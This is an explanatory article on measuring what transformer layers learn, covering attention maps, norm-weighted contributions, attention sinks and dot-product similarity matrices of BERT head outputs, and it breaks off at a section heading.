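# Measuring what transformer layers learn from vector norms and similarities

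## What a transformer layer computes and what can be measured in it

A transformer is a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and revises those vectors in a sequence of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now consist of a stack of such layers. In the basic design, every layer has the same structure but different weights, which are the numbers inside its matrices. Training adjusts the weights little by little, over a great deal of text, so that the model gets better at predicting words. Engineers don't assign tasks to particular layers, such as grammar to layer 3 and geography to layer 20. If the layers do divide the work in some such way, researchers have to discover it afterwards, mainly from the vectors.

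### One token's path through a layer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a starting vector, called the embedding, for each token, such as "bank" in "The river bank flooded". The embeddings are stored in a matrix with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe the Google model of that name, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Its smaller version has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. BERT also adds a vector that encodes the token's position, because attention by itself takes no account of word order.

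This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token. Each layer adds its output to the stream. We write $h_l$ for the stream entering layer $l$ and $h_{l+1}$ for the stream leaving it.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and it does so through several heads that work side by side. Each head has three matrices of its own. From the vector $x_i$ that it receives for token $i$, it computes a query, a key and a value:

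$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The queries and keys settle how much one token receives from another, and the values are what it receives. To update "bank", the head multiplies the query of "bank" with the key of every token it may use, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides each total by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and turns the resulting scores $s_{ij}$ into attention weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1:

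$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The vector $o_i$ is the head output. Suppose we consider only the words "river" and "bank", and "bank" has a score of 1.1 with "river" and 0 with itself. The exponentials of the scores are about 3 and 1, so the attention weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. If the value of "river" is (4,0) and the value of "bank" is (0,4), the head output for "bank" is 0.75 × (4,0) + 0.25 × (0,4) = (3,1).

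Attention divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because sums of products grow with the number of entries. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum of their products has variance $d_k$. Large sums would push nearly all the weight onto one token and leave almost no gradient for training.

Next the layer joins the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by another matrix, the output projection $W_O$. In the smaller BERT, 12 heads with 64 numbers each give 768 again. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) split $W_O$ into one slice per head, so that the attention part's output becomes a sum with one term for each head. The result is the same, but a researcher can now measure a head in two places, as 64 numbers before the projection or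 768 after it. "Head output" means the 64-number vector unless otherwise stated.

The second part, the feed-forward network or MLP, treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that widens it (to 3,072 numbers in the smaller BERT), applies a non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original width. In the original transformer, the function sets negative entries to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

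Both parts add their results to the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the whole layer, in the form most current models use, as two additions:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l, \qquad a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l, \qquad m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

The layer's contribution is then $a_l + m_l$, which equals the layer's output minus its input, $h_{l+1} - h_l$. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score for each word in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

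"Norm" in these equations is normalisation, which keeps the vectors at a manageable size. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both then multiply each entry by a learned factor, so the vectors that reach different layers still differ in scale. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examined these factors in 16 trained models from nine families and found that the ones attached to the MLP mostly change in size and direction with depth. Exceptions include Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma. Measurements of a vector just before and just after normalisation can therefore be quite different.

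For an input of 128 tokens, the smaller BERT offers these things to measure:

| Quantity | Symbol | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering a layer | $h_l$ | 128 × 768 |
| Attention weights | $\alpha_{ij}$ | 128 × 128 for each of 12 heads |
| Head outputs | $o_i$ | 128 × 64 for each of 12 heads |
| Output of the attention part | $a_l$ | 128 × 768 |
| Entries inside the MLP | | 128 × 3,072 |
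| Output of the MLP | $m_l$ | 128 × 768 |

### BERT and current language models

In BERT, each token can attend to tokens on both sides, so a head updating "bank" can use "flooded" as well as "river". Current language models process text from left to right. They set the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so "bank" receives nothing from "flooded".

The training tasks differ accordingly. Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the tokens at random and train BERT to recover them. They replace 80% of the selected tokens with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leave the remaining 10% unchanged. A left-to-right model predicts the next token at every position. Measuring how much of the task a layer can solve therefore means testing how well it recovers the selected tokens in BERT and how well it predicts the next token in a model like Llama.

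The placement of normalisation is a less visible difference, but it matters more for measuring vectors. BERT follows the original transformer almost exactly and normalises after the addition, so each part outputs $\text{LayerNorm}(h + \text{part}(h))$. In the equations of Csordás and colleagues, normalisation comes before each part and does not change the stream itself. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes this arrangement as the default in modern language models and gives GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA as examples.

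In models such as Llama, which normalise before each part, the stream is a running sum and its length tends to grow with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out. BERT rescales the stream twice in every layer, which prevents this steady growth. The rescaling also means that a layer's output minus its input no longer equals the sum of what its two parts produced. A curve of vector length against depth therefore has a different meaning in Llama than in BERT.

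Some current models fit neither description. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that OLMo 2 normalises each part's output before adding it to the stream, and that Gemma 3 normalises both before and after each part. In both models the stream remains a plain sum, so output minus input still measures what the layer added.

Two newer designs change the residual sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the single running vector with several parallel ones. Each layer mixes them into one input, and learned matrices then remix the parallel vectors and distribute the layer's output among them. Subtracting input from output would therefore include the remixing as well as the layer's own work. Kimi (2026) built its Kimi K3 model on Attention Residuals. In the full version of that method, as *Depth Memory* (2026) describes it, each layer receives a softmax-weighted average of the embedding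 and all earlier layers' outputs, so there is no single stream to subtract from. Applying a formula from Llama to either design requires first deciding which vectors it should use.

### Norm, dot product and cosine similarity

Most of the measurements come down to three quantities. The norm of a vector $u$ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The dot product of $u$ and $w$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both norms:

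$$\|u\| = \sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}, \qquad u \cdot w = \sum_k u_k w_k, \qquad \cos(u,w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\|u\|\,\|w\|}$$

The vectors $u$ = (3,4) and $w$ = (4,3) both have norm √(9 + 16) = 5. Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling $u$ to (6,8) raises its norm to 10 and the dot product to 48, but the cosine similarity stays at 48 / (10 × 5) = 0.96. The dot product depends on both the vectors' lengths and the angle between them. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle and ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction).

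Whether a measurement should take vector length into account depends on where in the model the vector is used. Attention scores are scaled dot products of queries and keys, so the length of a query or key affects what the model does, unless the model normalises them first, as OLMo 2 does. At the entrance to a layer in a Llama-type model, RMSNorm removes differences in length. It turns (3,4) and (6,8) into the same vector, roughly (0.85, 1.13), so the layer behaves identically in the two cases.

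The length of the residual stream still matters. Suppose the layer's contribution is (1,−1). Adding it to (3,4) gives (4,3), a turn of 16 degrees. Adding it to (6,8) gives (7,7), a turn of 8 degrees. The same contribution turns a longer stream less, which is why a late layer can produce an output as large as an early layer's and still change the stream's direction less.

### Three questions about what a layer learns

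The question "What does this layer learn?" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from answering one of them with a measure designed for another.

Researchers may want to know how much a layer changes its input vectors, how well a task can be solved from its output, or which features its vectors carry. If (3,4) goes in and (4,3) comes out, the layer's contribution is (1,−1), with norm 1.41, a little over a quarter of the input's norm. Comparing the norms before and after would miss this change, since both are 5. To test how well a task can be solved from the output, researchers can train a probe, which is a small classifier, on the layer's vectors while keeping the model fixed. A feature is a direction in the vector space that stands for one recognisable property of the input, such as "this noun is plural".

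A layer can change vectors greatly without changing a linear probe's accuracy. For example, if a layer only rotates every vector by 90 degrees, the probe does exactly as well after the layer as before it, because the probe's weights can undo the rotation. Probe accuracy, even at 95%, also does not show which properties of the text the probe relied on.

A layer can also matter for a prediction while changing the stream only slightly. Csordás and colleagues measured contributions in Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's open models, and found that layers in the second half, apart from the last few, change the stream much less relative to its norm than layers in the first half. But when they skipped layers one at a time, nearly all of them mattered for the word the model was predicting at that position. Most of these measurements use ten problems from GSM8K, a set of maths questions, although the paper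 repeats the main results on other Llama and Qwen models.

### Four tests for a number

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* that attention maps do not supply a "quantifiable language" that could measure or explain how well each layer learns, or what it learns. They propose a table of dot products between head outputs in BERT, which they describe as an initial proposal. Requiring a quantifiable language is reasonable but loose, because almost any number computed from a layer is quantifiable. Breaking the requirement into four tests makes it easier to judge candidate measures.

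A number should survive changes that leave the model's behaviour alone. Call this the invariance test. Ferrando and colleagues give the simplest case, a network that multiplies its input by two matrices in a row, $f(x) = xW_1W_2$. Rotate the vectors between the two matrices and build the opposite rotation into $W_2$:

$$f(x) = (xW_1O)(O^{-1}W_2)$$

Rotating the intermediate vectors and undoing the rotation in $W_2$ changes the vectors' entries but leaves the output the same for every input. It also preserves their norms, dot products and cosines. Doubling $W_1$ and halving $W_2$ leaves the output unchanged too, but quadruples every dot product between intermediate vectors. Stretching some directions more than others, and undoing this in $W_2$, also changes the cosines. Which changes preserve the output depends on where the vectors are measured. With a non-linear function between the two matrices,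 as in the MLP, arbitrary rotations no longer preserve the output.

The baseline test compares a measurement with the value expected if the layer had learned nothing. Csordás and colleagues explain that in a Llama-type model before training, every part produces an output of the same expected norm because its input is normalised. If those outputs point in unrelated directions, the norm of their sum grows roughly with the square root of how many there are, so a single output is half as long as the stream after 4 additions but only a tenth as long after 100. Relative contribution therefore declines with depth even in an untrained network, and only a departure from that curve can count as evidence of learning. Results should also be compared with what chance would produce. Halevi and colleagues count how often similar tokens share a sentence and compare the result with 33%, since their samples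 contain about three or four sentences each.

The intervention test requires changing the model. Removing or replacing part of a model and measuring the damage is called ablation. A simple form is to skip a layer by setting $h_{l+1}$ equal to $h_l$ and running the rest of the model. If a number is supposed to measure a layer's importance, skipping layers with high values should do more damage. The result depends on which damage is counted. In the Llama experiments, the small contributions of the later layers correctly predicted that skipping them would barely affect predictions at later positions, but were a poor guide to the effect at the current position. A measurement can also describe the vectors accurately but reveal little about the layer's work, and so fail this test, if it picks up information in the vectors that the model never uses.

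The last test is the content test, which says that the number should come with a name for what the layer represents. A cosine of 0.96 shows that two vectors point in nearly the same direction, but not whether what they have in common is grammar, topic or position in the sentence. This is probably the hardest of the four tests to pass with geometry alone, since lengths and angles have no labels. The name has to come from another source, such as the words in the input, the scores that the unembedding gives to the vocabulary, or categories that people have marked in the text beforehand.

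## Why attention maps do not show what a layer learns

An attention map is a grid of one head's attention weights for one piece of text. Each row belongs to a token the head is updating, and each column to a token it can take information from. Darker cells mean larger weights. In the earlier example, the row for "bank" would have 0.75 under "river" and 0.25 under "bank". The smaller BERT produces 144 maps for each input, one per head. Researchers say that a token "attends to" another when its row has a large weight in the other token's column.

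### What BERT's maps look like

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) collected attention maps for 1,000 random Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens each. Four heads put more than half of their weight, on average, on the previous token, and five did the same with the next token. Other heads followed grammatical relations. In head 10 of layer 8, the direct object of a verb gave its largest weight to that verb 86.8% of the time. The best fixed-offset rule, which always chooses the word two places to the left, was right 40.0% of the time. But no single head did well across all grammatical relations. The best one found the right word in 34.5% of cases, against 26.3% for the best fixed-offset rule.

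Much of BERT's attention weight went to tokens that don't represent words. Its input begins with a classification token and has a separator token after each passage. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly, two separators in a 128-token input would receive less than 2% of it.

Clark and colleagues suggest that the separator may serve as a "no-op", a place for a head to put weight when its function does not apply, since the weights must sum to 1. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. If the separator instead collected a summary of the passage for other heads to use, its own row should be spread over the whole passage, but more than 90% of that row's weight went to the separators themselves. To check the no-op explanation, they calculated how strongly BERT's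 prediction error responds to a small change in each weight. From layer 5 onwards, changing the weight on the separator had very little effect, so some of the darkest columns in the maps are among those where the weight matters least.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied versions of BERT trained further on specific tasks, such as recognising paraphrases. They sorted about 400 maps by hand into five types (vertical stripes, diagonals, a mixture of the two, blocks and everything else) and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. The "everything else" type made up 32% to 61% of the maps, depending on the task. They treat this as an upper limit on the share of heads that could capture structure beyond neighbouring words and separators. Nearly all the stripes fell on the special tokens, although the researchers had expected some to mark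 features such as nouns or negations.

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested what happens when heads are disabled. Two of the 144 heads gave high weights to pairs of words that annotators had linked by meaning, such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". When the researchers disabled each of these heads by giving every token the same weight, accuracy did not fall on any of the tasks. Disabling certain other heads improved accuracy by up to 1.2 percentage points, and disabling the whole first layer improved it by 3.2 points on one task, though that task had the smallest dataset, so chance may account for part of the gain. Equal weights also still let the value vectors through, so the experiment tests a head's learned pattern and not the whole head. Even so, a map that looks meaningful can belong to a head whose pattern the model doesn't need. Adding up maps over many texts doesn't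 solve the problem, since Halevi and colleagues report that little but a diagonal remains.

### The dispute over explanation

Researchers were already debating a related question, whether attention weights explain a model's individual predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this mainly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text word by word. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

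Jain and Wallace found that attention weights do not consistently match gradients, which measure how much a model's prediction responds to each word. They ranked the words of each text by both measures and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The average τ was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. It rose to about 0.65 on both when they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately. They suggest that the recurrent network lowers the agreement because its vector for one word may contain information from all the others.

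Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and produced almost the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. There were exceptions. When the model detected diabetes in a patient's hospital notes, shuffling changed the prediction a great deal, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

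Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, with the rest of the model frozen. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights by itself. They also argued that attention could be one explanation among several.

Their experiments support part of this reply. They first trained models with equal weights on every word. On a news task, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needed attention and altering it could prove little. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, although the weights differed less from the originals than in Jain and Wallace's experiment.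 Finally, they passed various sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the altered ones. On an anaemia task, however, the altered weights did just as well as the originals.

Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation should do. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a human reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. They accept that their results should make anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention cautious. The two papers are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Trained attention weights contain information about which words are useful, but a map alone cannot show that a prediction depended on the highlighted words.

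Recent work mostly doubts that attention weights alone explain a model's output, though *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as contested and notes that the early experiments largely used classifiers, not models that generate text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) considers raw weights insufficient evidence of causal importance and recommends intervening on the heads. It cites Serrano and Smith, who found in 2019 that removing highly weighted tokens often had little effect, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes ruined the result. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, likewise warns against treating visible weights as a faithful causal account. Attention can still be useful when combined with gradients, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible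 Foundation Models* (2026) reports that such methods generally do better than attention alone.

### Weights multiply vectors of different lengths

The map has a more basic gap, whatever one means by an explanation. It shows the weights but not the vectors that they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, make this precise with a short derivation. The model multiplies the head output $o_i$ by the head's slice of the output projection, $W_O^h$. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so

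$$o_i W_O^h = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j W_O^h) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O^h$$

Here $b_V$ is a constant vector that BERT adds to every value. What the head writes is thus a sum with one vector per token, and each vector's length is

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors have norms of 0.5 and 4. The tokens then contribute vectors of length 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The first token contributes half as much as the second, even though the map shows it with four times the weight.

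Measuring $f(x)$ instead of the value vector $v$ also helps with the invariance test, because doubling $W_V$ and $b_V$ and halving $W_O^h$ doubles the norm of every value vector without changing $f(x)$ or the model's behaviour.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to 992 Wikipedia sequences from Clark and colleagues' data, using all 12 heads in each of BERT's 12 layers. They first checked whether the transformed vectors differ enough in norm to matter. The coefficient of variation of the norms (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.22 across heads, so norms typically lay between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average. In the most variable head, norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

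The rank correlation between attention weight and the norm of the transformed vector was −0.69 for the separator token, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. When Kobayashi and colleagues plotted contributions instead of weights, the separators no longer dominated. This supports the no-op interpretation and explains why changing those weights had so little effect on BERT's predictions. For ordinary words, weight and length are almost unrelated, so the map is imprecise but not systematically wrong.

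Common words also have shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency, with the most common first, and averaged the norms and the weights over all heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the norm but only 0.06 with the weight. They conclude that BERT reduces the contribution of common words through shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. Without special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlations are 0.69 and 0.28, so the weights of ordinary words are somewhat related to frequency, though much more weakly than the norms are.

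Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times from different random starting points and used its attention to match each English word with a German one. They compared these matches with alignments made by people. When the model has just received "a" and is about to produce "student", it might attend to either "ein" or "Schüler", so they scored both possibilities. The table gives the alignment error rate in the best layer; a lower rate is better.

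| English word to match | Using weights | Using contribution norms |
|---|---|---|
| The word about to be produced | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| The word just received | 29.8% | 25.0% |

For comparison, two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The layer with the largest average contributions was also the best at matching the word just received, but it had an error rate of 83.0% on the word about to be produced. Large contributions show that a layer's attention part adds a lot, but not what information it adds.

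Attention maps also do not reliably show which heads matter. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) examined the heads that repeatedly survived pruning in BERT. Survival had almost no correlation with having the irregular kind of map that might contain linguistic information (0.015 with raw attention weights and 0.025 with norm-weighted maps).

### When long contributions cancel

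A norm ignores direction, so two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel. In this example, a head draws on three tokens:

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Norm of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | (4, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 |
| B | 0.4 | (−4, 0) | (−1.6, 0) | 1.6 |
| C | 0.2 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |

The head outputs (0, 0.8), which equals C's contribution even though C has the smallest norm, because the contributions of A and B cancel. Each norm still correctly measures how far deleting that term alone would move the output, which is 1.6 for A. Deleting A and B together would leave the output unchanged.

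In 2020, Brunner and colleagues proposed one remedy, "effective attention", which removes the part of a row of weights that has no effect on the output. In the table, raising the weights of A and B by the same amount does not change the output, so effective attention removes 0.4 from each and leaves 0, 0 and 0.2. In BERT, with 128 tokens and value vectors of 64 numbers, there are always at least 64 independent ways to change the weights without changing the head output. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) redrew BERT's maps with effective attention and found fewer vertical stripes and more blocks and diagonals.

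Effective attention removes only exact cancellation, so it misses near-cancellation. If a text had just two tokens, with vectors (4, 0) and (−4, 0.1), they would nearly cancel at equal weights, but no combination would give exactly zero, so nothing would be removed. Kobayashi and colleagues also criticize effective attention for depending on the length of the text and ignoring differences in vector length. To measure a whole layer, they add up what all its heads take from a given token before calculating the norm, which accounts for cancellation between heads but not between tokens.

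A simple alternative is to take the dot product of each token's contribution with the head's output and divide by the output's norm. In the example this gives 0, 0 and 0.8, which sum to the output's norm. A token whose contribution points against the output gets a negative score. The scores describe this head's output accurately, but a component that looks negligible here may lie in a direction that a later layer uses heavily.

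All these corrections apply within one layer. From the second layer on, the column labelled "river" represents a vector that already contains information from other words. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) used gradients to trace contributions back to the original input tokens, and the stripes and diagonals faded. Blocks remained visible up to layer 4, which suggests that BERT first gathers context within each passage. But as Kobayashi and colleagues point out, the gradient of a weighted sum with respect to one of its vectors depends on the weight and not on the vector's length, so gradients have the same problem as raw attention weights. Attention maps, corrected or not, also leave out the MLP.

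### Attention sinks

Current language models have their own version of BERT's separators. An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of the weight in many heads, usually the first token in the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) cites work by Gu and colleagues showing that early tokens attract high weights while their value vectors stay short, much like the separators in BERT. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains the consequence with the triangle inequality, which says that a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together:

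$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

If a head puts 95% of its attention weight on a value vector of norm 0.1 and the rest on value vectors of norm at most 4, its output has norm at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.295. When most heads put their weight on such small vectors, attention leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged, although the MLP can still change it.

The first token becomes a sink partly because of its position. In a left-to-right model it can attend only to itself, so its head output is its own value vector, while every later token can attend to it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that in nearly all the language models it examined, the first token, whatever it is, develops a few extremely large entries in its vector in the middle layers. Because no other tokens are mixed in, attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt, and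 the MLP then amplifies the result. Something similar can happen to full stops and line breaks when they attend mostly to themselves. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separated the effects of the special start token, the encoding of the first position and the forced attention to itself, and concluded that the lack of mixing in early layers contributes to sinks whichever token comes first. A dark first column in an attention map may therefore show very little about the text.

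The enormous entries are probably not the only cause of attention sinks. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models, and the first token's residual stream vector no longer grew unusually long. However, some of the excess attention to the first token may have remained. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists several designs that change the attention mechanism itself, including gated attention, which lets a head scale down its output directly and so reduces its need for a sink.

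Researchers still dispute whether sinks are idle. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, cites a recent analysis for the claim that the sink encodes structured, global information that shapes the model's output. Short value vectors do not rule this out, since a short vector added to many tokens can still matter if later layers respond strongly to its direction. Attention maps cannot settle the question, because an idle sink and an informative one could produce identical maps, each with 90% of a head's weight on the sink. Researchers would have to remove or replace the sink's contribution and see what changes.

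## Measuring similarity between the output vectors of an attention head

Attention maps don't show the vectors that a head produces. Halevi and colleagues, physicists at Bar-Ilan University, measure those vectors directly by calculating how closely a head's outputs for each pair of tokens align. Their peer-reviewed study appeared in *Physica A* in March 2026. All their results come from BERT-12, the smaller BERT, in the pretrained version that Hugging Face distributes. They number its layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer and layer 11 is the last.

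### Building the matrix

Each text in the study is 128 tokens long, so a head's outputs form a matrix $O$ with 128 rows and 64 columns. Multiply it by its transpose, which is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged:

$$C = OO^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = o_i \cdot o_j$$

The result is the context similarity matrix, a table of 128 × 128 dot products. It is symmetric, so it contains 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 distinct pairs of different tokens. The diagonal holds each vector's squared norm, its dot product with itself. Halevi and colleagues set the diagonal to zero to make the other entries easier to compare.

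Each entry depends on attention weights as well as on values. Substituting the formula for the head output gives

$$o_i \cdot o_j = \sum_k \sum_l \alpha_{ik}\,\alpha_{jl}\,(v_k \cdot v_l)$$

Two tokens can therefore have similar outputs because they attend to the same tokens, or because they attend to different tokens whose values are similar. In the example from the first section, "river" and "bank" had the values (4,0) and (0,4), which are at right angles, and the head output for "bank" was (3,1). Suppose "flooded" attends equally to both words, giving an output of (2,2). The outputs for "bank" and "flooded" then have a dot product of 8 and a cosine similarity of 0.89, only because both are mixtures of the same two values.

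Trained models have further sources of similarity. *Exclusive Self Attention* (2026) examined a left-to-right model with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,024 text sequences. Value vectors within the same head and sequence tended to be positively correlated, and tokens gave relatively high weights to themselves, so a head's output for a token tended to resemble that token's own value vector. BERT may differ in the details, but a similarity of zero is probably the wrong baseline for judging whether two head outputs are unusually similar.

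### How one long vector can dominate

The entries are dot products, so they grow with the length of the vectors. Take three tokens from the study's sample text, which is about policing at British airports, and give them invented outputs of two numbers each: "police" (1,2), "policing" (2,3) and "airport" (14,0). With the diagonal set to zero, the matrix is

| | police | policing | airport |
|---|---|---|---|
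| police | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| policing | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| airport | 14 | 28 | 0 |

The vectors for "police" and "policing" point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. The vector for "airport" is 63 degrees away from "police" and 56 degrees away from "policing", but it is about four times as long as the longer of the two. Its dot product with each of them is therefore larger than the dot product between "police" and "policing".

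Halevi and colleagues deliberately left the vectors unnormalised so that the matrix would reflect both similarity and size, since longer vectors may have more influence on what the model does next. This is reasonable, because the head's output reaches the output projection with its length intact. However, a large entry can come from vectors that point in similar directions or from vectors that are long, and the matrix alone doesn't separate these cases. Printing the norms and cosines next to the matrix would distinguish them.

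### Which pairs count as similar

To pick out the strongest pairs, they divide each matrix by its largest value and keep the entries above 0.3. In the example, the two "airport" pairs score 14/28 = 0.5 and 28/28 = 1 and pass, while "police" with "policing" scores 8/28 = 0.29 and just fails. Because of this scaling, whether two tokens count as similar can depend on the length of a third token's vector. If the vector for "airport" were half as long, (7,0), the largest entry would be 14, and "police" with "policing" would pass with a score of 8/14 = 0.57.

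Dividing by the largest value cancels the effect of doubling all the outputs of a head, but not the effect of stretching some directions more than others.

The exact threshold of 0.3 may not matter. Halevi and colleagues report that the vast majority of normalised entries are below 0.1 and that there is a large gap between 0.1 and 0.6. If the gap exists in every head, a threshold of 0.2 or 0.5 would select the same pairs. But they do not plot this distribution. They do plot the distribution of the total attention that each token receives in a single head of layer 11, using 2,000 texts. They use those totals to find the separators between sentences. That distribution also has a gap around 0.3, but it does not support the threshold on similarity because it measures a different quantity.

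The researchers presumably set the diagonal to zero before dividing by the largest entry, but they don't give the order of these steps. The order matters because the largest entry of the full matrix always lies on the diagonal, since no dot product can exceed the squared norm of the longest vector. In the example, that entry is 14 × 14 = 196, and dividing by it would leave no pair above 0.15. The researchers also don't specify whether the classification and separator tokens are included, or how many pairs are selected in a typical text. The number of pairs affects every pooled result, since a text with 200 selected pairs counts ten times as much as a text with 20.

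### From layer 1 to layer 11

Adding up attention maps over many texts had left only a diagonal, in some heads shifted by one place to the previous or next token. Halevi and colleagues trace this to weak diagonal weights that are present in every text and accumulate. The similarity matrices show more variety between layers. Here they are next to the attention maps for single texts:

| Layer | Where attention goes | Which outputs are similar |
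|---|---|---|
| 1 | Widely spread, with the classification token receiving most | Pairs all over the text |
| 6 | Near the diagonal | Tokens close to each other |
| 11 | Full stops and commas | Tokens in the same sentence |

Each matrix behind the last column sums the 12 heads of a layer for one text. Histograms of the distance between similar tokens are consistent with these matrices. In layer 1 the distances look almost random, in layer 6 nearly all are very short, and in layer 11 they are somewhat longer but still short.

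The two columns for layer 6 look alike, and the formula for the matrix suggests why. If a head gives equal weight to the five tokens centred on the one it is updating, and all value vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, then the outputs for neighbouring tokens share four of their five value vectors and have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. For tokens two places apart the cosine is 0.6, and from five places on it is 0. This head would produce a bright band along the diagonal even if the text were nonsense. The band in layer 6 may therefore add little information to the attention map.

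Researchers could check this by feeding the model random words. If BERT's layer 6 showed the same band for random words as for Wikipedia text, the band would come from the head's use of position and not from syntax. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) includes such a control in its study of models in which some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. It measures cosine similarity at every distance from 1 to 4,096 tokens and reports that these layers produce a recency bias in the residual stream.

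In layer 11, nearly all heads have attention maps with dark columns under the full stops and commas. The weights in those columns must differ from sentence to sentence, because the similarity matrix has blocks. If the weights were the same for every token, every output would be identical and the matrix would have one uniform colour.

Halevi and colleagues make the blocks visible by drawing lines through the matrix at the tokens that receive the most attention, then averaging the similarity in each resulting rectangle. Heads whose attention maps look nearly the same have their strongest rectangles in different places, most often along the diagonal. The researchers suggest that this method could be a practical way to divide a text into segments by meaning. The matrix does add information to the attention map here, although some of the strong entries had no evident linguistic sense, and the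 researchers describe these as noise.

### Distances and sentences compared with chance

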